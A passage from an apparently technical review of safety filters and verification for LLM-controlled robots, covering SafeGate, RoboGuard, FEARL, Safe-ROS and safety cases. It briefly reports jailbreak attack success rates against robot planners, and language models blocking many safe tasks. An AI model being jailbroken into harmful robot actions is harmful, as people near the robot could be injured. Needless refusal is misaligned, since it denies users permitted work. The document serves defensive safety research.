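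Knowing an object's type may not be enough to judge whether an action is safe either. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out that a full cup near electronics needs different handling from an empty one. An object's history also matters, since a cloth that looks clean may have paint inside its folds. They argue that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the rule, judged on particular evidence at a particular time.

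### SafeGate: a fixed decision on a model's hazard report

SafeGate, introduced in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), is meant to find hazards that nobody has written down for the task. It has six stages, the first four of which come before the robot acts.

| Stage | What it does | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis | Lists possible hazards and missing information | Language model |
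| 2. Hazard binding | Matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people | Not specified |
| 3. Decision gate | Authorises the command, rejects it or defers to the user | Fixed rules |
| 4. Contract compilation | Combines the templates' conditions into a safety contract, from which a planner writes a plan | Text substitution for the contract; a language model for the plan in the tested version |
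| 5. Plan verification | Checks the plan against the contract | Symbolic execution and the Z3 solver |
| 6. Runtime monitoring | Checks the contract before and after each action and halts the robot on a violation | Fixed rules applied to a description of the scene |

In the first stage, the language model examines the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each level it checks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous consequences of an action that is safe in itself.

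The gate rejects a command that involves a severe hazard nothing can prevent. It defers if it is unknown whether a severe hazard is preventable, a hazard matches no template, critical information is missing, or the model is unsure about a critical hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command. These five yes-or-no conditions have at most 32 combinations, so it would be easy to prove that the gate authorises a command only when all five are false.

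A hazard that the language model doesn't list also leaves all five conditions false, so the gate responds as if there were no hazard. An unpreventable hazard leads to rejection only if the model rates its severity as high or critical, so a rating of "moderate" can change a rejection to an authorisation.

A contract for delivering hot coffee might contain three kinds of condition. An invariant could require the robot to stay at least a metre from children while it holds the cup. A guard could require a sealed lid before the robot hands the cup over, and an abort condition could halt the robot if somebody steps into its path. SafeGate steps through the plan symbolically, tracking where things are, whether they are hot, sharp or sealed, how near people are, and which doors and appliances are open or on. The solver checks that every invariant holds in every state, that each guard holds before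 its action, and that no abort condition ever becomes true. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command.

This check shows only that the plan satisfies the contract in the simulated states. If the scene description wrongly lists hot coffee as cold, a plan that carries it past a child can pass the check.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on a synthetic benchmark of 230 tasks, using GPT-4o as the language model. They also gave the tasks directly to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to authorise, reject or defer each one. The published percentages correspond to 100 unsafe, 83 safe and 46 ambiguous tasks, which add up to 229 rather than 230.

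| System | Unsafe tasks authorised, of 100 | Safe tasks blocked, of 83 | Ambiguous tasks deferred, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 | 33 |

SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe tasks, deferred four and rejected two. It did much worse on the ambiguous tasks, where it should have asked for more information. It deferred only 13 of these and made a firm decision on the other 33. Obi and colleagues say it authorised some of those 33 but don't say how many. The zero in the first column therefore doesn't mean SafeGate never let a robot proceed without information it needed.

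Even for clearly unsafe tasks, no errors in 100 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the trials are a random sample of the tasks the robot will meet, which synthetic tasks are not. SafeGate also blocked all 30 scenarios in a household simulator, but none were safe, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for the last three stages, from trials on a real robot, so nobody has measured how often the contracts and the Z3 check miss a dangerous plan.

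### RoboGuard: a model that writes the formulas

RoboGuard starts from general rules that people write, such as not to harm anyone, and has a language model work out what they mean in a particular building. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed it mainly against jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that a model ignores its safety training. The model that interprets the rules is separate from the one that plans, and it never sees the user's request. It receives the rules, a description of the robot and a map of regions and objects, and it writes temporal logic. If the map shows a person in region 3, for example, it might write

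G ¬goto(region_3).

RoboGuard combines these formulas into one specification, φ_safe, and converts it into an automaton that checks the planner's proposed sequence of actions. If the plan satisfies the specification, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with compliant behaviour.

The central theorem is that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. The theorem doesn't establish that φ_safe is the right specification. Ravichandran and colleagues state that safety depends on whether the formula matches what the designer meant, and that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. A rule about chemicals could therefore fail if the map mislabeled a bottle or the model wrote the wrong formula.

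The experiments measured how often attackers got the robot to carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. In simulation, the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard succeeded 92.3% of the time against the unprotected planner and 2.3% of the time with RoboGuard. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks, every one of which succeeded without it. The planner still completed every safe task.

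The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. Some tests, for instance, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the formulas, and the attackers' success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The theorem applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

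Obi and colleagues got much worse results when they ran RoboGuard on their own benchmark. It authorised 39 of the 100 unsafe tasks and blocked 21 of the 83 safe ones. They were testing a competitor to their own system, and they don't list the rules they gave it. Their tasks also include hazards that come from missing information, such as a request to deliver a bottle with unknown contents, and RoboGuard can't ask the user questions.

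*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system that uses a vision-language model to infer from camera images which areas are dangerous, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. A controller then keeps the robot out of them. CORE doesn't need a map or site-specific rules. The guarantee is probabilistic, and the controller relies on the system identifying each dangerous area before the robot enters it. According to Tsai and colleagues, the remaining failures in 30 trials with a four-legged robot came from misinterpreting the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

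*From Words to Safety* (2025) reports similar weaknesses in a navigation filter that takes its rules from spoken or written language. Ambiguous instructions and missed objects produce the wrong safe area, and an overcautious outline of an object can leave the robot unable to move.

### FEARL: a small network verified for every context

FEARL avoids grounding by limiting its rules to quantities that sensors measure. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, divide the controller into two parts. A large model processes images and instructions and reduces them to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context z. A neural network with two layers of 32 units takes the context and the safety sensors' readings s, and chooses the action. For each region R of sensor readings, the requirement is:

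if s is in R, the network does not choose an action forbidden in R, for any context z.

The requirement covers every value of z, so a network that meets it stays within the rules even if the large model hallucinates. The small network is learned, so it isn't a rule-based filter, but the rules are the specification it is verified against.

The verifier, ε-ProVe, searches for regions of the input space in which the network meets the requirement. In the simulated tasks, it certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the space. The certificate is statistical, with at least 99.99% confidence that violations occupy no more than 0.5% of the certified volume. Outside the certified regions, a runtime shield checks each action against the rules and replaces it if necessary.

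A small share of the volume can still be a large share of the robot's time. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of violations is at most

ρ · D · μ,

where ρ is the permitted share of errors, μ is the certified share of the space, and D is the highest density of the robot's visits compared with an even spread. For one indoor robot with 11 LiDAR distances, ρ is 0.005 and μ is 0.789. Suppose each distance stays in one half of its range. The robot then uses at most 1/2¹¹ of the sensor space, so D is at least 2,048 and the bound is at least 8. A rate can't exceed 1, so in this case the theorem gives no protection.

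The evidence for FEARL's safety on these tasks is therefore mostly experimental. In simulation, Corsi and colleagues recorded no violations with the shield, compared with rates of up to 2.7% without it. The shield sometimes lowered the success rate considerably. With an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot actions, the rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%, although the shield replaced only about 1% of actions. A physical robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs with the shield and 11 of 18 without it. It collided in five runs without the shield and in none with it, but 18 runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of 15%.

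The indoor rules also show that distance rules can have gaps. One forbids driving forward when the middle three LiDAR rays all read 20 centimetres or less. Neighbouring rays are about 6 centimetres apart at that distance, so a thin chair leg straight ahead may shorten only the central ray. As written, none of the five rules then forbids driving into it. The rules can also conflict. When obstacles are close on both sides, they together forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the robot's only actions, so the shield has no safe action to substitute. A realizability check would find this conflict, and adding a stop action would resolve it.

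With five rules and three actions, the shield could check every command using little computation and no statistical certificate. Corsi and colleagues' approach is more useful when a robot has many constraints and a continuous range of actions, because finding a safe replacement at every step can then take too long.

### Two views of what filters can do

Filters are useful because they allow robots to use controllers that nobody can verify. Corsi and colleagues note that existing tools can't verify models of this size, and that showing very high reliability by testing alone would take too many trials to be feasible. Checking a language model's input or output text can't replace a filter. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From bits to atoms*, explain that an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a dangerous movement, and that text checks don't establish whether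 an action respects physical limits. They recommend runtime mechanisms and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands.

The opposing view is that the rules themselves are the limiting factor. Obi and colleagues argue that constraint checking catches only what an engineer thought to check. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher and obeys every distance rule, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. They also warn that a more capable robot attempts more kinds of task and so meets more hazards that its protection may not cover. Stopping isn't always enough either, since a robot that abandons a task while holding a full container still has to put it down safely.

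The evidence from RoboGuard and CORE supports this second view for rules about meaning, because the reported failures came from wrong or missing rules and boundaries. It doesn't weaken the case for a speed limit or a stop rule on an inspection robot, which has few possible actions and far fewer hazards. Restricting what a robot can do also reduces the number of rules it needs. For example, if a robot can't pour liquids, its filter doesn't need to recognise bleach.

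For hazards that remain, Tsai and colleagues propose a test that engineers can apply to any filter. They keep the request and the positions of a lamp and a pitcher the same, and change only whether the lamp's cord would pull the pitcher when the lamp moves. If the filter allows the same movement in both cases, either its rules don't cover the hazard or its perception failed to detect the cord.

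## What a verified filter leaves unproved about the whole robot

The proofs about Safe-ROS cover two pieces of software. For the complete chain from laser to wheels, Benjumea and colleagues rely on tests in a simulator and a laboratory. In one test, the robot visited three inspection points and returned to its starting position.

The simulated building was a nuclear waste store with walls and storage containers. The planner steered the robot too close to them so often that the researchers changed move_base's settings to keep its paths out of unsafe regions. Even then, the filter stepped in several more times. Benjumea and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter is both effective and necessary. The tests do support the claim that it is necessary, since the planner clearly needed supervision. They are weaker evidence that it is effective, because the paper doesn't report the number of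 runs, close approaches, successful stops, needless stops or collisions.

In the laboratory, the obstacles were cones and barrels. The researchers moved some of them away from their mapped positions before the mission and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. This result does not show how often the LiDAR misses obstacles, because a missed obstacle would not count as a failure.

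Benjumea and colleagues write that, in simulation, the agent stopped the robot before it reached the safety threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the printed Java program, which adds too_close only once a reading is already below 0.05. Either the tests used another setting or the sentence is loosely worded.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, proposes measurements that would make such tests more informative. These measurements include safety incidents per hour of operation, the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags, and the time from detecting a hazard to starting the response.

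Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the evaluation a proof of concept, note that it rests on idealised models without real-world trials, and say that the tests address local safety and don't show that the whole system is safe. They plan simulations designed for statistical analysis and further physical trials. But they also write in their evaluation that under a verified, independent and diverse filter, "critical safety properties are always preserved" even if the supervised components are unpredictable. Their prototype isn't independent, and their evidence supports only the narrower claim in their discussion, that the guarantees mainly cover the filter's internal decisions.

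### Obstacles the filter never learns about

The node that flattens the LiDAR's point cloud keeps only points within a chosen band of heights. A cable hanging across an aisle half a metre above the floor may be above that band. If so, it never appears on /scan, the agent never forms the belief too_close, and the robot drives into the cable even though every proof still holds.

A runtime monitor is little help here, because a scan that misses the cable looks like a scan of an empty aisle. The evidence has to come from trials with the objects the sensor is most likely to miss, such as thin, black, shiny, transparent and overhanging ones. Testers would place each at several distances and angles and count the misses. A pressure-sensitive bumper could detect some of the objects the sensor misses, if the robot moves slowly enough to stop after contact without doing damage.

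A miss has worse consequences when the planner and the filter share a LiDAR, as they do in Safe-ROS. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 obstacles that aren't on its map, and the LiDAR misses ten of them for the whole approach. The planner can't avoid those ten. Suppose it also mishandles 20 of the 990 it can detect. The filter then has to act 30 times.

| Filter's sensor | Times the filter must act | Times it is blind | Share |
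|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own LiDAR | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| A separate sensor that independently misses 1% | 30 | 0.3 on average | 1% |

The LiDAR misses only 1% of obstacles, but those are the ones for which the robot most needs a filter. Testing the robot with visible barrels in its path won't reveal this problem, because both programs can detect the barrels.

A second LiDAR of the same model protects against a broken unit but not against glass, which both would miss. *Safe-SDL* describes the same weakness in an automated laboratory. The laboratory's mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish an unwanted by-product from the intended compound because both had the same mass-to-charge ratio, so the system went on to the next reaction and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which identifies molecules by a different physical principle. A mobile robot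 could similarly use ultrasound or a bumper to detect glass that LiDAR misses.

### Faults in the computer and the wheels

The filter's Java program can also fail because of the software around it. If the planner uses all the processor's time, the program may read a scan too late. If memory runs out, the operating system may kill the program. In the published model, the override keeps its last setting if the agent sends nothing, so it would go on forwarding commands.

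Benjumea and colleagues note that neither their operating system nor Docker, which packages the software into isolated containers, has been verified to functional-safety standards. They also leave ROS's message-passing unverified. They suggest using either a safety-certified operating system, which would add complexity, especially in nuclear work, or a verified program that runs on a small processor without an operating system.

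Researchers can verify some of this layer. Luckcuck and colleagues list a project that applied the model checker SPIN to Ach, a library that passed messages between programs on a humanoid robot. But a correct message library still depends on the operating system to run the sender and receiver in time. An engineer should therefore also inject faults into the finished robot by killing each program in turn, filling the memory, overloading the processor and unplugging the network. The key measurement in each case is how far the robot travels before it stops.

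A motor driver can fail so that a wheel keeps turning after a zero command. The override has still met its contract, and sending more zeros won't help. The robot needs a second way to stop, such as a switch that cuts power to the motors. On a ramp, cutting the power could let the robot roll away unless its brakes close when they lose power. Braking tests need to cover the heaviest load, the steepest ramp and the slipperiest floor the robot will encounter.

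*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why these tests need real hardware. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, covering matters such as collisions, the point of contact and the force applied. They used Dafny, runtime monitors, simulation and a physical test rig. The monitors detected the faults the researchers injected. The rig showed that the physical hardware fell short of some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

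### Hazards without a rule

A LiDAR that scans horizontally detects no obstacle above a descending staircase, so the stop rule does not trigger and the robot can drive over the edge. The inspection robot could also drive through a contaminated puddle and spread the contamination on its wheels. Neither accident violates R1, the five-centimetre rule, and further work on R1 would not prevent either one.

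Benjumea and colleagues say their approach suits work with safety properties that people can state explicitly. They expect this to be feasible for many nuclear tasks, where operations are tightly constrained, but not in every field.

The evidence for coverage is a table that lists every known hazard, the rule or other protection that deals with it, and the person who accepts any remaining risk. For the stairwell, the protection might be a physical barrier. A second team should repeat the hazard analysis without seeing the first team's results, because hazards that only one team finds suggest that both teams missed others. Rules that depend on what an object is also need evidence about perception, since a filter can't enforce a rule about bleach if the perception system mislabels the bottle.

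### When the stop itself is dangerous

The Safe-ROS filter treats zero velocity as the safe state. Benjumea and colleagues warn that whether stopping is safe depends on where the robot is. The robot might stop in the path of a closing shield door, block an escape route, or halt beside a radioactive source that gradually damages its electronics.

Someone may then have to retrieve the stopped robot. If the dose rate there is 2 millisieverts per hour and the retrieval takes 15 minutes, the worker receives 0.5 millisieverts. Forty such retrievals would reach the usual UK annual limit of 20 millisieverts for a radiation worker. The robot is meant to keep people out of such places, so the frequent stops in the simulation matter even if every stop prevented a collision.

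Some robots cannot be made safe just by stopping. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the radio signal may fail. The drone would fall if it just switched off its motors, so its engineers worked on a response in which it retraces its path and lands safely.

A safety argument for the inspection robot would have to define where it is safe to stop and what happens afterwards. Benjumea and colleagues suggest storing waypoints inside the safety system, so that a verified, independent module could guide the robot back. They add that recovery would depend on the surroundings and on what the main control system can do. If the recovery used move_base, the robot would rely on the planner that the filter had just overruled. An independent module would need its own estimate of the robot's position, which is much harder to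 verify than a comparison with 0.05.

### A failure budget

Some invented numbers show how little perfect logic can change on its own. For each demand, meaning each time the robot needs the filter to stop it, let the sensor fail with probability 0.01, the logic with 0.001 and the actuator with 0.005. If the failures are independent, the stop fails with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.016.

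With perfect logic, the middle term disappears and the result is about 0.015. The table compares this with other improvements.

| Design | Sensor | Logic | Actuator | Failed stops per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0159 |
| Perfect logic | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0150 |
| Actuator that fails half as often | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0135 |
| Second sensor, fully independent | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0061 |
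| Second sensor, 10% of failures shared | 0.0011 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0071 |

In the last row, a tenth of each sensor's failures have a common cause that disables both sensors. These shared failures add 0.001 to the total, while independent failures of both sensors at once add about 0.0001. Perfect logic would remove a larger share of the total when the hardware is better. With two independent sensors, it would lower the total from 0.0061 to 0.0051, a reduction of about one sixth, compared with one sixteenth for a single sensor.

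The logic column is the weakest part of this calculation. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety of electronic systems, assigns failure rates to random hardware faults, such as a worn-out component, but doesn't give software faults a probability like 0.001. It treats software faults as systematic, because the same program in the same state with the same inputs fails every time. For software, the standard calls for more rigorous development methods as the risk rises, and it recommends formal methods among them.

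In Safe-ROS, for example, if nothing ever removed the belief too_close, the agent would respond to the first obstacle and ignore every later one. It would ignore no obstacles on missions with one and half of them on missions with two, so no single failure rate describes the program. A proof that covered repeated obstacles would rule out this fault, which is a stronger result than a drop in failure rate from 0.001 to zero suggests.

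The robot's safety also depends on how often the filter has to act. IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure per demand only for safety functions with at most one expected demand a year. For functions that act more often, it uses dangerous failures per hour. With five demands an hour and 0.016 failures per demand, the robot would fail to stop about once every 12.5 hours. For a function in frequent use, the least strict of the standard's four levels allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Tuning the planner so that the filter rarely has to act therefore also makes the robot safer, and Benjumea and colleagues' changes to move_base's settings may have prevented more collisions than any improvement to the agent could.

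A short series of tests can't distinguish a good filter from this one. At 0.016 failures per demand, 30 stops would all succeed 62% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01 takes about 300 demands without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000. The trials would also have to resemble the demands the robot will face at work, including obstacles that are hard for its sensors to detect.

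### Would a hardware cut-off do?

An industrial laser scanner with a built-in protective zone can open a relay and cut motor power when something enters the zone, without ROS, Java, a message bridge or a Dafny model. Building and verifying an agent to do the same thing therefore needs a justification.

Benjumea and colleagues concede that there is no strong answer for the rule in the paper. The cut-off would also keep working if the robot's main computer crashed. *Safe-SDL* describes a similar last line of defence for pressure vessels, where relief valves and rupture discs release excess pressure without relying on the control system.

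Their reply is that the filter should later handle richer behaviour, such as returning to a door. That is a fair reason to develop the method, but the program verified so far doesn't need an agent, and nobody has yet verified the richer behaviour that would need one.

The agent and a hardware cut-off can work together. The agent could respond at a larger distance by slowing down, choosing another route or returning to the door, while the cut-off stops the robot at the shortest distance at which braking still prevents contact. An error in the agent would then cause a needless stop instead of a collision, as long as the two don't depend on the same sensor. The designers would still have to decide how the robot leaves a place where the cut-off keeps it stopped.

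### Proofs about models and proofs about machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that no one can prove how a running program will behave. He held that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is, in his view, part of a physical process, and people learn what a physical process does by observing it, which cannot give the certainty of a proof.

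In the Dafny model of the override for a robot in a nuclear store, only `stop_callback` can change the flag that holds the robot still. In a real computer, radiation can also change the flag by flipping a bit in memory. If the flag changes from true to false, the next driving command reaches the motors, even though the proof contains no error.

The usual reply is that every use of mathematics in engineering has this gap. A bridge's load calculation applies to a model of the bridge, and engineers rely on it because they have separate evidence that the steel and the foundations match the model. A proof about software likewise depends on the processor carrying out instructions as its manual describes. Engineers can support that premise with error-correcting memory, radiation tests and long experience with the same chip. Fetzer's argument also applies to testing, since a robot that stopped yesterday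 can be expected to stop today only if the relevant conditions are the same.

Fetzer is right that no proof can make it certain that a particular robot will stop. A proof can still establish the more modest claim that, if the machine executes the program faithfully, no sequence of commands from the planner can get past the override during a stop. This is useful because tests could never cover all the sequences. Agent model checking gets a little closer to the real robot by running the agent program itself, but it uses a modified virtual machine and invented percepts, so its result is still about a model of the robot's computer and surroundings.

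### How a proof enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers often draw it as a tree with the main claim at the top. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater inspection vehicle whose developers used Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw such trees, to break the mission's main objective into smaller claims.

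For the inspection robot, the main claim might be that the risk of hitting a container in a specified waste store is acceptably low. A proof about the filter supports only one part of the argument for that claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What Safe-ROS offers so far |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's logic requests and enforces a stop | Model checking, deductive proof, comparison of model and code | A check of the agent's beliefs and a proof about a model of the override |
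| The robot detects every relevant obstacle | Counted sensor trials | Tests in which the robot stopped for obstacles it detected |
| The robot stops before contact | Measured delays and braking, and a stopping-distance calculation | Successful stops at unstated speeds |
| No single fault disables both planner and filter | Separate hardware, analysis of shared causes, fault injection | Different programming languages, but a shared LiDAR and computer |
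| The robot is safe where it stops | Defined safe positions and a tested recovery procedure | A statement that this remains to be done |

The table lists **independence** as a separate claim because the other branches rely on it. The override's proof covers any command the planner might send, but not a planner that uses up the processor's time or corrupts the filter's memory. Farrell and colleagues write that the nuclear robot's control and safety systems must be physically separate, with enough redundancy. Their overview lists redundancy and segregation among the assurance evidence for this case, but that describes the intended design better than the published prototype.

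**Tool qualification** means showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for how people use its output. IEC 61508 distinguishes tools whose errors could put a fault into the running program from tools that could only fail to reveal one. AJPF and Dafny's verifier belong to the second group. Dafny's compiler belongs to the first if its output runs on the robot, and it then needs stronger evidence. Engineers can run the verifiers on programs with known faults, repeat a check with a different tool and record the exact tool versions. Benjumea and colleagues report using Dafny 3.4.4 and acknowledge that nuclear site operators or regulators would have to accept both tools before anyone deployed the system.

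In the UK, the company that holds a nuclear site licence must make the case that a robot is safe. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation assess that case, but the regulator doesn't certify robots. Under their guide on computer-based safety systems, inspectors look for two kinds of support. The first is excellence in production, which covers the developers' standards, design methods and testing. The second is independent confidence-building, in which people outside the development team examine and test the finished system. A proof by the developers belongs mainly to the first. Another team could contribute to the second by rerunning the proofs, writing its own properties from the hazard analysis and testing the installed code. Farrell and colleagues still list acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

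### How a limited result can grow in citation

*Safe-SDL* presents Safe-ROS as a practical example of formal verification. The paper says that Safe-ROS expresses requirements in temporal logic, such as a rule that the robot must stop "within the specified time bound" after it detects an obstacle, and that model checking exhaustively verifies that the control software satisfies these requirements.

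Safe-ROS verified no time bound, since its property specifies only "eventually". That property also concerns what the agent believes, whereas the description in *Safe-SDL* concerns what the robot does. A laboratory engineer who relied on that description could omit a timing analysis from a safety case, believing that someone had already done it.

*Safe-SDL* is more careful elsewhere, saying that the verified parts of systems like Safe-ROS are usually a small fraction of the code and that joining them to unverified parts needs carefully specified interfaces. The misleading sentence is a reason to quote the exact formula, its assumptions and the program version they apply to in a safety case, rather than a later paper's summary.

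### Dates in the EU Machinery Regulation

Manufacturers who sell robots in the European Union must also follow machinery law. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation.

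The European Commission still has to write those requirements. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy says in its *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) that they must apply from 2 August 2028. They will cover areas such as risk management, data, technical documentation and human oversight. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

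AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must serve a safety function or be able to endanger people's health and safety if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category for which the regulation provides third-party assessment. Some categories always need an outside assessor. For others, a manufacturer that follows a suitable harmonised standard may do the assessment itself.

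The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the categories that always need an outside assessor. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A filter with fixed, hand-written rules doesn't fit this description. If a learned vision model supplies the filter's percepts, the safety function depends on machine learning, and the manufacturer should settle with an assessor whether the model counts as self-evolving. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to keep learned components out of the filter where a simple sensor is enough.

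The regulation also contains cybersecurity provisions, which matter for a robot if any program on the network might cancel its stop. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone them to December 2027. EUROGIP's August account of the amendment does not mention a delay, so manufacturers should plan for January 2027 unless the Commission announces a change.

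The July amendment doesn't apply in Great Britain. According to the Department for the Economy's document, the UK government has laid rules that continue to recognise EU machinery requirements and the CE mark there, and it intends to update Britain's own machinery regulations in line with the EU's. Meeting machinery law would not be enough to make the nuclear safety case, because that case concerns one robot's use at one site.

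### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can put these questions to anyone who claims to have verified a rule-based filter.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Which hazards does the filter cover? | A table that links each hazard to a rule or another protection, including hazards that have neither |
| What exactly did the tool prove? | The formula itself, with its subject, its deadline and all its assumptions |
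| Can the dangerous condition occur in the model? | A run that reaches it, and deliberate faults that make the check fail |
| Does the verified program run on the robot? | Generated code, or a line-by-line comparison of model and code that covers data types and threads |
| Do the verified parts fit together? | A proof that each part's guarantee implies the next part's assumption |
| Can a command reach the motors another way? | Separate wiring, or a list of permitted senders that a monitor checks while the robot runs |
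| Is there room to stop? | A threshold based on top speed, with measured delays and braking |
| What can the sensor miss? | Counted trials with thin, dark, shiny, transparent and overhanging objects |
| What do the controller and the filter share? | An analysis of shared sensors, power, processors and software |
| What happens if the filter dies? | The measured distance to standstill after testers kill each program and unplug each sensor |
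| How well did it perform in tests? | The number of demands, failed stops and needless stops, with the speeds |
| Is the robot safe once it has stopped? | Defined safe positions, a release condition and a tested way to retrieve the robot |
| Could simpler hardware enforce the rule? | A comparison with a cut-off, or a verified behaviour that a cut-off can't provide |
| Who else has checked the evidence? | An independent team that reran the proofs and tested the installed version |
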